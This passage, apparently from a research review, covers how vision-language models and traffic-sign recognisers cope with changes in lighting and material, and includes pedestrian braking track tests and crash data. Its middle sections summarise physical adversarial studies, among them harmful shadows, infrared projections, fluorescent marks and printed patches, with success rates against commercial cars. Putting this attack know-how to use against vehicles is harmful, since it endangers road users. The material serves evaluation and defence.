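In the two-choice task, people were right in 80.2% of trials. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.0% and Gemma-4-31B scored 75.7%, while both versions of the older LLaVA-1.6 scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing. Size explains little of the difference among the larger models, since Qwen2.5-VL has 32 billion parameters and scored only 60.9%.

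In each trial, either the lighting or the shape differed between the reference and the candidates, but never both. The researchers repeated the task with added visual context, and then with a third candidate as well.

| What changed, and who answered | Two candidates | Two, with context | Three, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, people | 0.773 | 0.744 | 0.621 |
| Lighting, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.799 | 0.768 | 0.631 |
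| Shape, people | 0.831 | 0.801 | 0.653 |
| Shape, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.741 | 0.723 | 0.558 |

Under new lighting, the model outscores people by at most 2.6 percentage points, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues call the two performances comparable. Under new shapes, it scores 8 to 10 points lower than people. People did worse with a change of lighting than with a change of shape, while the model showed the opposite pattern. This difference is not visible in their overall scores, which are similar.

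Adding context slightly lowered average accuracy for both people and Qwen3.8-27B. But on the fifth of trials that were hardest for each model without context, adding it raised accuracy, most of all in small models. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues conclude that VLMs use context, although it is hard to know how much of the rise is real.

A model that guessed at random seven times on every trial would score about 24% on its worst fifth of trials, then about 50% on those same trials when retested, without using any context. Models close to guessing would gain most from this effect, and the researchers did find the largest gains in such models. Choosing the hard trials from a separate set of runs would remove the problem. The evidence that context matters is stronger for the small colour networks tested in rendered rooms.

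In another task, up to two of the six candidates were correct. Most models selected too many in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. People picked exactly the right set in 21% of trials and Qwen3.8-27B in 11%, although both chose the right number about equally often.

The last task showed pairs of objects and asked whether the material was the same, which object was glossier and which was more metallic. When the materials differed and Qwen3.8-27B reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, it still called the material the same in 39.5% of pairs. People did so in 14% of such cases. A bias towards "same" can be mistaken for constancy, because "same" is the right answer whenever only the light has changed. The matching tasks avoid this problem by forcing a choice between candidates.

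Human judgements of gloss are an imperfect standard. When the roughness and metallic settings were identical and only the lighting differed, people reported a difference in gloss 62.8% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B responded similarly, which shows that a model can agree with people by making the same errors.

### ConstancyBench and ColorBench

Two larger comparisons from 2025 cover models that are now old. One of them, *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), introduced ConstancyBench, a set of 236 questions about colour, size and shape constancy, based mostly on photographs and videos. The researchers tested 155 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mean accuracy was 0.588 for colour, 0.584 for size and 0.723 for shape. The study gives no human score, so the low colour figure could reflect weak models, hard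 questions or both.

Larger models tended to score higher on colour, but the relation is weak. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about 10% of the variation in colour scores (R² = 0.097), and a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a gain of about 0.10. In the Qwen2-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.900, the 7-billion model 0.700 and the 72-billion model 0.760. Most colour scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that the test had about 50 colour questions. With so few questions, chance alone can move a score by about 0.10 in either direction.

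*COLORBENCH* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models. The robustness part of the benchmark has 493 pictures, each with a question whose answer doesn't depend on colour. The researchers made nine recoloured versions of each picture by rotating the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, only the object in question, or only the largest unrelated region. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions.

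Scores ranged from 38.7% for the smallest model to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, which rose to 69.9% when it was prompted to reason step by step. People did not take this part of the benchmark, but they scored 92.0% on its colour-recognition questions, where the best model scored 82.9%.

ColorBench's robustness scores are weak evidence of how well models handle changes in lighting. Rotating the hue by 180° turns a red sign cyan, and no ordinary lamp shifts the colours of a whole scene that way. The tests that recolour a single object come closer to testing reflectance invariance, because the change is more like repainting the object.

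The all-ten rule also mixes stability with accuracy. If a model answers each version correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$, and GPT-4o's 46.2% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.93. But if it got either all ten versions of a picture right or all ten wrong, the same score would mean that its accuracy was 46.2% and that recolouring never affected whether it answered correctly.

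### Searching for lighting that misleads

These benchmarks use changes that the researchers chose in advance. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead searched for lighting that would lower a model's confidence in the correct label. They relit 300 photographs of 30 kinds of object with IC-Light, a generative relighting model, to simulate three extra lamps. The search adjusted the position, brightness and spread of each lamp. One penalty kept the relit picture similar to the original, and another kept the lamps apart. The search ran for up to 200 rounds, with 20 lighting set-ups in each.

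Four versions of CLIP labelled 93% to 98% of the original photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell by 5 to 26 percentage points under randomly placed lamps and by 14 to 51 points under the lamps found by the search. The researchers then showed the misleading pictures to models that write captions and answer questions, such as LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2. The share of correct answers fell by 20 to 26 points, even though the search had targeted only the image encoders.

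Results under random lighting are the better guide to everyday risk, because street lighting is rarely as bad as the worst of several thousand set-ups. Even the drop in performance under random lighting may not be entirely due to light, because the relighting software may also have changed surfaces. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the original photographs at 3.65 on a four-point scale, the randomly relit ones at 2.2 to 2.6, and those relit with the worst lighting found by search at 2.1 to 2.2. The study has no human recognition scores to show whether the objects were still identifiable.

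It is also doubtful that VLMs can judge lighting reliably. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether a real photograph or a generated picture had more realistic lighting. For at least one image generator, the generated picture was chosen more than half the time.

### Commercial models from 2026

AppCon-Bench includes no commercial models, but Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open-weight models in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*. In one task, the models named the colours of eight standard patches under five lights, from 2,700 to 9,000 kelvin. On average, a model gave a patch its most frequent name in 68% to 85% of the renderings.

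Many of those stable names were wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 78% partly by answering "brown" for nearly every warm-coloured patch. When the researchers counted only patches that a model had named correctly at 6,500 kelvin, seven of the eight models tied at 73% and the commercial models lost their advantage. Only two or three patches per model met that condition, so the tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good. If a picture contains only the patch, even a perfect observer can't separate the surface's colour from the light's.

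In another task, the models used a chart of 24 colours to estimate the colour temperature of the light. The commercial models were off by 715 to 1,056 kelvin on average and the open-weight ones by 1,358 to 2,133. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 5,500 kelvin for all 27 images, so its estimate did not depend on the light.

### Constancy, or familiar training images?

A VLM may give stable answers because it separates light from surface, or because its training images already covered most combinations of the two. Sun, Wang and colleagues call the first functional constancy and the second correlational constancy. A model trained on thousands of images of orange jackets in sun, in rain and under street lamps can label the next one correctly without estimating the light. The difference appears when an image shows a new fabric under an unusual lamp.

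The colour-temperature task used the ColorChecker, a standard photographic chart that is common in training data. When Yue and colleagues replaced its colours with 24 random ones, GPT-5.4's average error rose from 715 to 1,417 kelvin and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1,056 to 1,793, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 978 to 752. So two of the three models seem to depend on having seen the chart before. This dependence isn't necessarily a fault, since photographers also use a card of known colour to judge the light, but it won't help on a street without familiar objects.

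AppCon-Bench's images are new renderings, so the models cannot simply have memorised them, which suggests a more general ability. But the base materials and lighting panoramas come from public collections, and the best model was weakest when shape changed. The shapes in those tests were mostly ridged and bumpy spheres, which rarely appear in photographs. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that these artificial shapes may partly explain the gap.

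A sharper test changes the image so that the correct answer reverses. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 27 classic illusions, such as one in which two equal lines look unequal. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original images but 4.5% on versions altered to make the familiar answer wrong. When the illusion pattern was removed, the same kind of alteration lowered its score only from 96.6% to 52.2%, so it could detect many of the changes when the picture didn't resemble a famous illusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such drop, scoring 45.5% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions.

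The same design would work for colour constancy. A yellow sign under the reddish lamp described earlier produces the same pixel values as an orange sign under white light. A tester could render both signs in full scenes, so that only the surroundings show which lamp is lighting the sign. A model with colour constancy should answer "yellow" for the first and "orange" for the second, while a model that uses only the sign's pixels must give the same answer for both.

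The tester would then repeat the pairs with lamps and materials that are rare in photographs, to separate constancy from familiarity with similar training images. Familiarity could not easily explain the results if accuracy held up, but it would be the better explanation if accuracy fell only for the rare combinations. Disabling one clue at a time, as Heidari-Gorji and colleagues did with their network, would show which parts of the scene the model uses. None of the studies above combines these steps.

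### Why matching materials is not yet recognising hazards

In AppCon-Bench's matching tasks, the reference is always in view and the object is the only one in its picture, but a vehicle has no sample of safety fabric to compare with. It has to assign a category to something that may be small, half hidden and badly exposed, and it may have only a fraction of a second. Recognising the material isn't enough to determine the category, since the same orange fabric can be worn by a road worker or made into a tarpaulin. The benchmark's materials vary in roughness and metallic quality but, unlike safety clothing, not in fluorescence or retroreflection.

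A matching score also counts every wrong choice equally, although missing a worker is usually far worse than braking for a tarpaulin. The tendency to select too many candidates could even be the safer fault in a pedestrian detector, up to the point where false alarms cause accidents.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to practical recognition with *RoboStressBench*, which tests 16 VLMs on locating objects, judging their state and planning actions in scenes a robot might meet. For some scenes, they compared accuracy before and after edits that made the picture harder to read. The Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. The InternVL3.5 models barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.9%, but only because they were already nearly always wrong. These paired figures pool changes in lighting, material, viewpoint and layout, so they don't isolate the effect of light.

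Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% on scenes that were too dark overall and 31.1% on scenes with misleading reflections. The two groups use different pictures and questions. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens (word fragments), which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 are the newest commercial models in any of these studies, and both now have successors.

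When a model controls a machine, a change in lighting can make the machine fail its task. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports tests of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one set of simulated tasks, its success rate fell from 84.0% under normal lighting to 1.6% under a spotlight that the researchers had optimised to make it fail.

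## Worst-case light and surface changes on traffic signs and signals

The misleading lamps that Liu and colleagues simulated and the spotlight that disabled OpenVLA both came from searches for harmful lighting. In these worst-case trials, researchers look for any change within a set limit that makes a recogniser fail, whereas in random trials they count how often ordinary changes do so. Security researchers have run many worst-case trials on traffic signs, often with real signs and lamps. They call a trial a success when the recogniser gets the sign wrong, so a high success rate is bad for road users.

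### Worst-case and everyday failure rates

Let $C$ be the set of allowed conditions, $p(c)$ the share of the time that condition $c$ occurs, and $y_i$ the true label of sign $i$. The two failure rates are

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{c \in C}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{c}) \ne y_i\big], \qquad \text{everyday} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c \in C} p(c)\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{c}) \ne y_i\big]$$

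Suppose 1,000 equally common shadows can fall on each of 100 signs. For each of 95 signs, exactly one shadow makes the classifier wrong, and for the other five, no shadow does. The worst-case failure rate is 95%, but the probability that the classifier mislabels a random sign under a random shadow is 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.095%. A car that passes 100 signs a day would misread one roughly every ten days.

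The everyday rate can't exceed the worst-case rate as long as $C$ includes all the everyday conditions. A low worst-case rate would therefore be very reassuring, but a high one is a poor guide to everyday risk. A search can miss a harmful shadow, so the rates researchers report are lower bounds on the true worst-case rate. Researchers can search over surface changes in the same way, as *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) does with natural damage.

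### Shadows on signs

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow test in which software darkens a triangle on a photograph of a sign, searching for a triangle that causes the classifier to misidentify the sign. Inside the triangle, it multiplies the CIELAB lightness by a coefficient $k$ and leaves the two colour coordinates unchanged. In photographs of real shadows, $k$ averaged 0.43.

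The researchers tested two small networks, one trained on 16 kinds of US sign and the other on 43 kinds of German sign. Both labelled at least 99% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives the share of images for which the search found a harmful shadow.

| Lightness left in the shadow ($k$) | US signs | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 97.4% |
| 0.43 | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.70 | 72.7% | 66.7% |

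These simulated shadows lower only the CIELAB lightness, which makes colours more saturated than a real neutral shadow would. A neutral shadow multiplies all three channels by the same number, so the orange sign from the fixed-rule examples would keep its red-to-green ratio of 2.14. In the simulation, the ratio rises to about 3.3 at $k = 0.43$ (treating the channels as linear sRGB), and the rule that classifies anything above 3 as red would mislabel the sign. Some of the failures in the table may therefore come from this colour change.

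Real shadows also caused failures. Outdoors in sunlight, Zhong and colleagues moved a camera towards a shadowed 25 mph sign, and the network misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, classifying it as "speed limit 35" in 95.9% of them. The researchers outlined the sign by hand in every frame, so the network did not have to find it. In a dark stairwell lit by a flashlight, the network was wrong in 95% to 100% of frames for each of four speed-limit signs.

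Researchers simulated how long a shadow can make a vision system misread a traffic sign as the sun moves. For eight German speed-limit signs, the error lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes. One 30 km/h sign, under a shadow the researchers had picked because it was harmful, was misread as 80 for two minutes and then as 20 for another 45 seconds. If that shadow caused no other errors during a 12-hour day, the sign would be misread about 0.4% of the time. However, the simulation covered only ten minutes, so there could have been other errors.

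### Added visible light

*Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that adds simulated sunlight, headlights or flashlights to a picture of a sign and searches for lighting that makes the classifier misidentify it.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) uses both tests to evaluate a training method called LAMDA. The researchers altered images of German signs to mislead one small network, then showed them to four other networks with ordinary training. These four correctly labelled 96% to 99% of the unaltered images, but 71% to 76% of the images with added light and 57% to 71% of the images with shadows. Because the alterations targeted a different network, these are not worst-case figures for the four.

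Fluorescent marks also add light, by turning ultraviolet light into visible light. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) reports tests of such marks under an ultraviolet lamp on a closed road. The camera was in a Tesla Model Y, but a separate computer did the recognition, so the results don't apply to Tesla's own system. As the surrounding light rose from 200 to 3,000 lux, the share of frames that four classifiers misread fell from 99–100% to 75–84%, and the share in which two detectors missed the sign fell from 88–92% to 26–31%.

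The decline makes physical sense because the glow adds a roughly fixed amount to each pixel, while the light reflected by the sign grows with the surrounding light. At 3,000 lux, the ratio of glow to reflected light is one-fifteenth of what it is at 200 lux.

### Near-infrared light

People see wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but typical camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light between 780 and 1,000 nanometres. The image equation therefore has to include these wavelengths, and a sign can reflect light that the camera records but people cannot see. This light appears red, purple or magenta in the image, depending on the sensor. A filter can block it, but *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) says that manufacturers often leave the filter out of vehicle cameras because it adds cost and worsens vision in dim light.

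*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models at distances of 5 to 20 metres, using a camera without a filter and an infrared light source in front of a sign. It compared a position of the light source that a search had identified as harmful with one that the search had not. The table gives the share of frames in which two networks mislabelled a stop sign.

| Position of the light, network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
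|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Found by search, ConvNeXt | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other position, ResNet-50 | 1% | 5% | 86% | 100% |
| Other position, ConvNeXt | 0% | 0% | 1% | 63% |

Up to 10 metres, nearly all of the harm depended on the search. The comparison used a deliberately poor position, so a random position might do more damage than the last two rows show. With the light switched off, both networks labelled every frame correctly.

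On a German 30 km/h sign, the same two networks were wrong in 2% to 17% of frames at 5 metres and in 77% to 99.5% at 10 metres. When Kühr and colleagues drove a camera past this sign at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, between 23% and 98% of frames had the wrong label across seven networks and five runs. At night, with car headlights on the sign, errors at 5 metres were generally more common than by day. Kühr and colleagues did not test in bright daylight because the camera's exposure would be too short to capture the whole pattern. Fitting an infrared filter restored the correct label in every frame for the two networks they checked.

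Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto signs under about 1,000 lux of ordinary light, usually with the camera 4 metres in front of the sign. They tried to have each sign misread as a specific other sign, such as a stop sign as a speed limit, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. In the main tests, all indoor attempts and 80% to 100% of outdoor attempts succeeded, depending on the target label. In a separate outdoor test, attempts to have a yield sign misread as a priority-road sign succeeded 70% of the time. Indoors, the success rate fell to 90% with a second camera and was below 100% from some other camera positions. When the camera was in a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, 80% to 99% of frames were misclassified.

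### Patterns that detectors mistake for signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how often a detector reports a sign that isn't there when shown printed pictures that look like artwork or logos. This measures whether the detector classifies too wide a range of images as stop signs, rather than whether it mislabels real signs. The attack's overall success rate against YOLO v5 was 83.3%, at distances of up to 30 metres and several angles.

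| Light | Reported as a stop sign | Reported as a 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Darkness reduced the false stop signs, probably because it made the print harder to see. It has the opposite effect on fluorescent marks and infrared light, which stand out more in dim surroundings. The sunny trials were also about 16 times brighter than the brightest light in which Zimmer and colleagues could produce clearly visible infrared patterns.

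Not all of these reports are absurd. Among 121 people, 21% thought the printed pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

### Printed patches near traffic lights

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, printed patches to make YOLO detectors label a red light as green. The patches worked on photographs from four public collections. When the researchers put them in front of a real construction-site signal and photographed it from 2 to 10 metres away, some patches stopped the detector from reporting the red light but did not make it report a green one. The researchers judged the real-world results by eye and gave no success percentages.

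A traffic signal emits its own light, so a patch beside it barely changes the lamp's pixels. When such a patch causes a wrong label, the error must come mainly from how the detector uses the surroundings. Flachot and colleagues' colour networks also depended on context, but they used it to estimate the light falling on a surface, which doesn't help with a lamp.

### Which labels flip, and what protects a sign

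Speed limit signs seem to lie close to one another's decision boundaries. In Zhong and colleagues' trials with real shadows, every sign was usually misread as a neighbouring speed limit, except the 45 mph sign, which was usually misread as "signal ahead". When Zimmer and colleagues simulated infrared patterns on German signs in near darkness, the patterns caused speed limits to be misread as the highest limit 99.9% of the time and as the lowest 96.1% of the time. A stop sign was misread as a speed limit only 76.4% of the time, which they attribute to how different the two signs look. But the stop-sign figure was 98.5% for US signs, and every attempt on a stop sign succeeded in the main physical tests with a stationary camera, so a distinctive appearance offers limited protection.

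Text on a sign doesn't reliably prevent misreading either. The network misread speed limits under a shadow even though the digits were still in the picture. Text does influence detectors, however. Ma and colleagues tested eight detectors on two sets of pictures from an earlier method, one with the word "STOP" and one without. On average, the detectors reported a stop sign in 45.8% of trials with the word and 15.3% without it.

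A change of colour alone may be less harmful than a pattern. Zimmer and colleagues found that signs lit by a plain spot of infrared light were still labelled correctly. Kühr and colleagues put discs of visible coloured light in front of a stop sign. At 5 metres, the red, green and yellow discs never changed the label, while the blue, cyan and magenta ones always did. Stop signs contain neither green nor blue, so the detector was evidently not just checking for red. Blue is the usual background of German signs that give instructions, such as "keep right", which might explain the difference. At 20 metres even the red disc caused an error every time, perhaps because the lettering and outline cover fewer pixels. None of these trials tinted a whole sign by increasing amounts, so they can't show how large a colour shift can get before shape and text are no longer enough for recognition.

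### Transfer between models

A failure transfers if a change designed to mislead one model also misleads another. Zimmer and colleagues measured transfer between four networks trained on the same German signs. Simulated infrared patterns misled the network they were made for in 95% to 98% of cases, and the other three in 56% to 77%. For two detectors, patterns that hid a sign from one also hid it from the other about 93% of the time.

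Results on real signs are more uneven. Kühr and colleagues reused their recordings of the infrared-lit stop sign to test ten more models. At 5 metres most made no errors, but at 20 metres eight were wrong in every frame, though one of those eight also made errors at that distance with the light off. Ma and colleagues' printed stop-sign pictures, made for YOLO v5, fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames on a sunny day.

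A vehicle maker can't count on protection from keeping its network secret. A second network would catch some errors, but far fewer than if the two networks failed independently.

### Whole vehicles and commercial systems

Most of these trials test a classifier or detector on its own. A vehicle can also compare frames over time, consult a map and use other sensors, so a wrong label in one frame may not affect the driving.

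Pavlitska and colleagues tested this objection with a self-driving research car whose software combines detections over time with a map of traffic lights. The map filtered out lights that didn't exist. At junctions with several relevant signals, a patch beside one of them had no effect on the decision. At junctions with one signal, the patches only lowered the software's confidence under a clear sky, but under cloud they sometimes made it read red as green, and the car kept its speed. Within 7 metres, the software sometimes switched rapidly between red and green, so the car alternated between steady driving and full braking. The software always recovered the red label within 2 metres, which was too late for the car to stop before the line.

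*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that commercial cars resisted most printed patches. The researchers drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph, in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and patch, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies, which had tried the patches on other recognition models.

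Three of the four cars also remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only on passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign needs to appear only once. If the approach has $m$ stretches and the patch works in each with probability $x$, Wang and colleagues calculate

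$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, a patch hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time.

The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it may make hiding look harder than it is. A shadow that misleads a network at 20 metres may well also mislead it at 15, as in the outdoor trial where the network misread every frame. Memory also can't explain all of the cars' resistance, because the one car without it was never fooled and the only car that was fooled had it.

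Other results on commercial cars are less reassuring. Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their printed pictures on a sunny afternoon, and the cars reported a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of passes. This fits the idea that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones, although the cars and patterns differed from those in the earlier tests. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) reports that attacks using retroreflective patches on signs had success rates of at least 60% against the sign recognition of a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. People rated these signs almost as natural as unaltered ones. Neither infrared study tested a production car's own recognition system, so the risk from infrared light on the road remains unmeasured.

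## Track tests and crash records of camera-based vehicles

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. Many new cars have a version that also detects pedestrians. A track test of such a car covers the whole process, from the light on the pedestrian to the force on the brakes, in conditions not designed to mislead the car. Testers measure the car's speed but not the labels its software assigns to objects, so they have to infer what the software recognised.

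### Reflective clothing on a dark track

The best-known test of how clothing and light affect automatic braking for pedestrians comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at a right angle.

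The dummy wore one of four outfits: a black sweatshirt and trousers, the same clothes with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints, a retroreflective jacket with black trousers, or white clothes. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The researchers tested all 12 combinations of outfit and lighting with low beams, and also tested the black clothes with high beams and no roadway light.

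In the tests reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The report also gives the average speed reduction for each combination tested.

| Car and roadway light | Black | Black with strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
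| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

With high beams, black clothes and no roadway light, the CR-V slowed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%. The Forester stopped in time in every run except one. In that run, with the strips at 10 lux, it slowed by more than 80%.

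More light usually helped the cars slow for a dummy in black, but not for one in white. With the dummy in white, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, and the CX-5 did slightly worse with each increase in light. The best clothing also depended on the light. For the CX-5, the jacket was safer than black clothes on an unlit road but less safe at 20 lux.

### How much the speed figures reveal

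Small delays in braking can produce large differences in the table. If a car travelling at speed $v_0$ needs a distance $D$ to stop, and it starts braking at a constant rate when the dummy is a distance $d$ away, the share of speed it loses before impact is

$$r = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{d}{D}}$$

At 25 mph, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance $D$ is about 7.8 metres. A car that starts braking 4.0 metres away loses 30% of its speed, and one that starts 7.6 metres away loses 84%. The CX-5's improvement between 0 and 20 lux with black clothes could therefore come from braking about a third of a second earlier. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% could come from braking only a tenth of a second later.

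That calculation assumes that all the runs in a cell had similar results, which may not be true. One collision was 2% of the Forester's runs, which implies about 50 runs, or roughly four for each of the 13 combinations. With four runs, a single run without braking would lower an average of 95% to about 71%. The CR-V's worse result at 20 lux is therefore a reason to test more, but only weak evidence that extra light harms its performance.

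The collision rates suggest that the two cars tended to fail in different ways. With the 13 combinations weighted equally, the CR-V lost an average of 19% of its speed. It avoided the dummy in 16% of runs, so complete stops account for most of that loss, and it seems usually to have either stopped or barely braked. The CX-5 lost 38% on average but avoided the dummy in only 12% of runs, so it must often have braked too late or too gently. A detector close to its decision boundary would produce the CR-V's pattern, and one that recognised the dummy late would produce the CX-5's, though other faults could produce either pattern.

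### Where the failure could lie

In the study's most informative comparison, at 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for a pedestrian in plain black clothes but not at all for one in black clothes with strips. The fabric was the same and reflected the same light from the towers, so darkness can't explain the difference. Adding the strips somehow stopped the car from braking for a pedestrian it could otherwise detect.

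One possibility is that reflectance invariance failed, so that the image still showed a person but the classifier no longer labelled it as one. Strips on the limbs break a body into separate bright bars, and the training images may have contained few people who looked like that. Kidd says drivers quickly recognise a person from the way such strips move, but that the moving strips probably confounded the cars' sensors.

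The strips might also have degraded the image. They reflect headlight beams back towards the car, and a camera that shortens its exposure to compensate would darken the rest of the body. Very bright strips can also spread light over neighbouring pixels. In either case, information would have been lost before the image reached the classifier, and better training would not recover it.

Roadway light offers a partial check on this explanation. The strips reflect the towers' light back toward the towers, so extra roadway light brightens the black fabric in the camera's view much more than it brightens the strips. If poor exposure were the whole problem, the cars should have started to brake as the roadway light increased, but they never did. However, 20 lux may have been too little to make a difference, since the strips would still have been far brighter than the fabric.

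The fault could equally lie outside the camera. Top Gear Philippines identifies the systems tested as Honda Sensing, Mazda's i-Activsense and Subaru's EyeSight. EyeSight uses two forward-facing cameras, while the Honda and Mazda systems combine one camera with radar. A system with two kinds of sensor needs a rule for what to do when they disagree, and a cautious rule might prevent braking to avoid stopping for a road sign. The Subaru Forester's second camera lets it measure distance without recognising the object first, which may explain its success, but the three cars also differ in their headlights, software and braking logic, and the test varied none of these separately.

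Kidd and Spivey also leave the cause open, writing that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms "too brittle". A tester would need the camera's RAW frames and the detector's output from each run to find the cause. If the frames showed a recognisable person and the detector reported nothing, the classifier would be at fault. If the detector reported a pedestrian and the car kept going, a later stage would be at fault.

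### Newer cars and real work clothing

IIHS put its reflective strips on black clothes, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested clothing closer to real workwear in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its dummy wore either ordinary clothes or an outfit that meets the US standard for Class 3 high-visibility clothing, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material.

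AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3, again at 25 mph with the dummy crossing. Dealers calibrated the sensors of every car except the Tesla, whose maker says it doesn't need calibration, so poor calibration is unlikely to have caused the failures. A force sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the test driver had not braked.

By day, the high-visibility outfit never worsened the cars' performance and sometimes improved detection. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance in one car to a complete loss of detection in another. Headlights supply little of the ultraviolet and short-wavelength visible light that makes fluorescent fabric glow, so after dark the retroreflective strips dominate the outfit's appearance, and the results become as uneven as those of IIHS.

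AAA had tested earlier versions of the same models in 2019, and none of them avoided the dummy at night. In 2025, the cars avoided it in 60% of night runs when it wore ordinary clothing, although the results differed between models. Despite this improvement, a buyer can't assume that a particular car will detect pedestrians at night, or that a car that does will also detect someone in work clothing.

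Neither AAA nor IIHS varied the dummy's skin tone, so their tests provide no evidence on whether pedestrians with darker skin are at greater risk at night. Also, when a dummy wears long sleeves and trousers, most of the light it reflects to the camera comes from its clothing.

### Crashes by day and by night

Track tests use a few cars and one kind of crossing, so crash records are a useful check. IIHS reports that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27% but makes a negligible difference on dark roads.

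A 2022 IIHS study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes compared crash rates for identical vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, summarises the results.

| Condition | Difference with pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% fewer injury crashes |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% fewer injury crashes |
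| Night, without street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower odds of a crash |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower odds of a crash |
| 50 mph or more | no difference |

The first two rows show almost the same benefit in daylight and under street lamps, even though street lamps are far dimmer than the sun, change the colour of the light and put shadows in new places. The benefit disappeared only where there was no street lighting. The systems seem to fail there more because there is too little light than because the light is different.

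Speed may partly explain why the systems showed no benefit on unlit roads, because these are often fast rural roads and the systems also made no difference at high speed. The track results suggest that darkness still matters by itself, since the CX-5 approached the black-clad dummy at 25 mph each time and slowed far less without roadway light.

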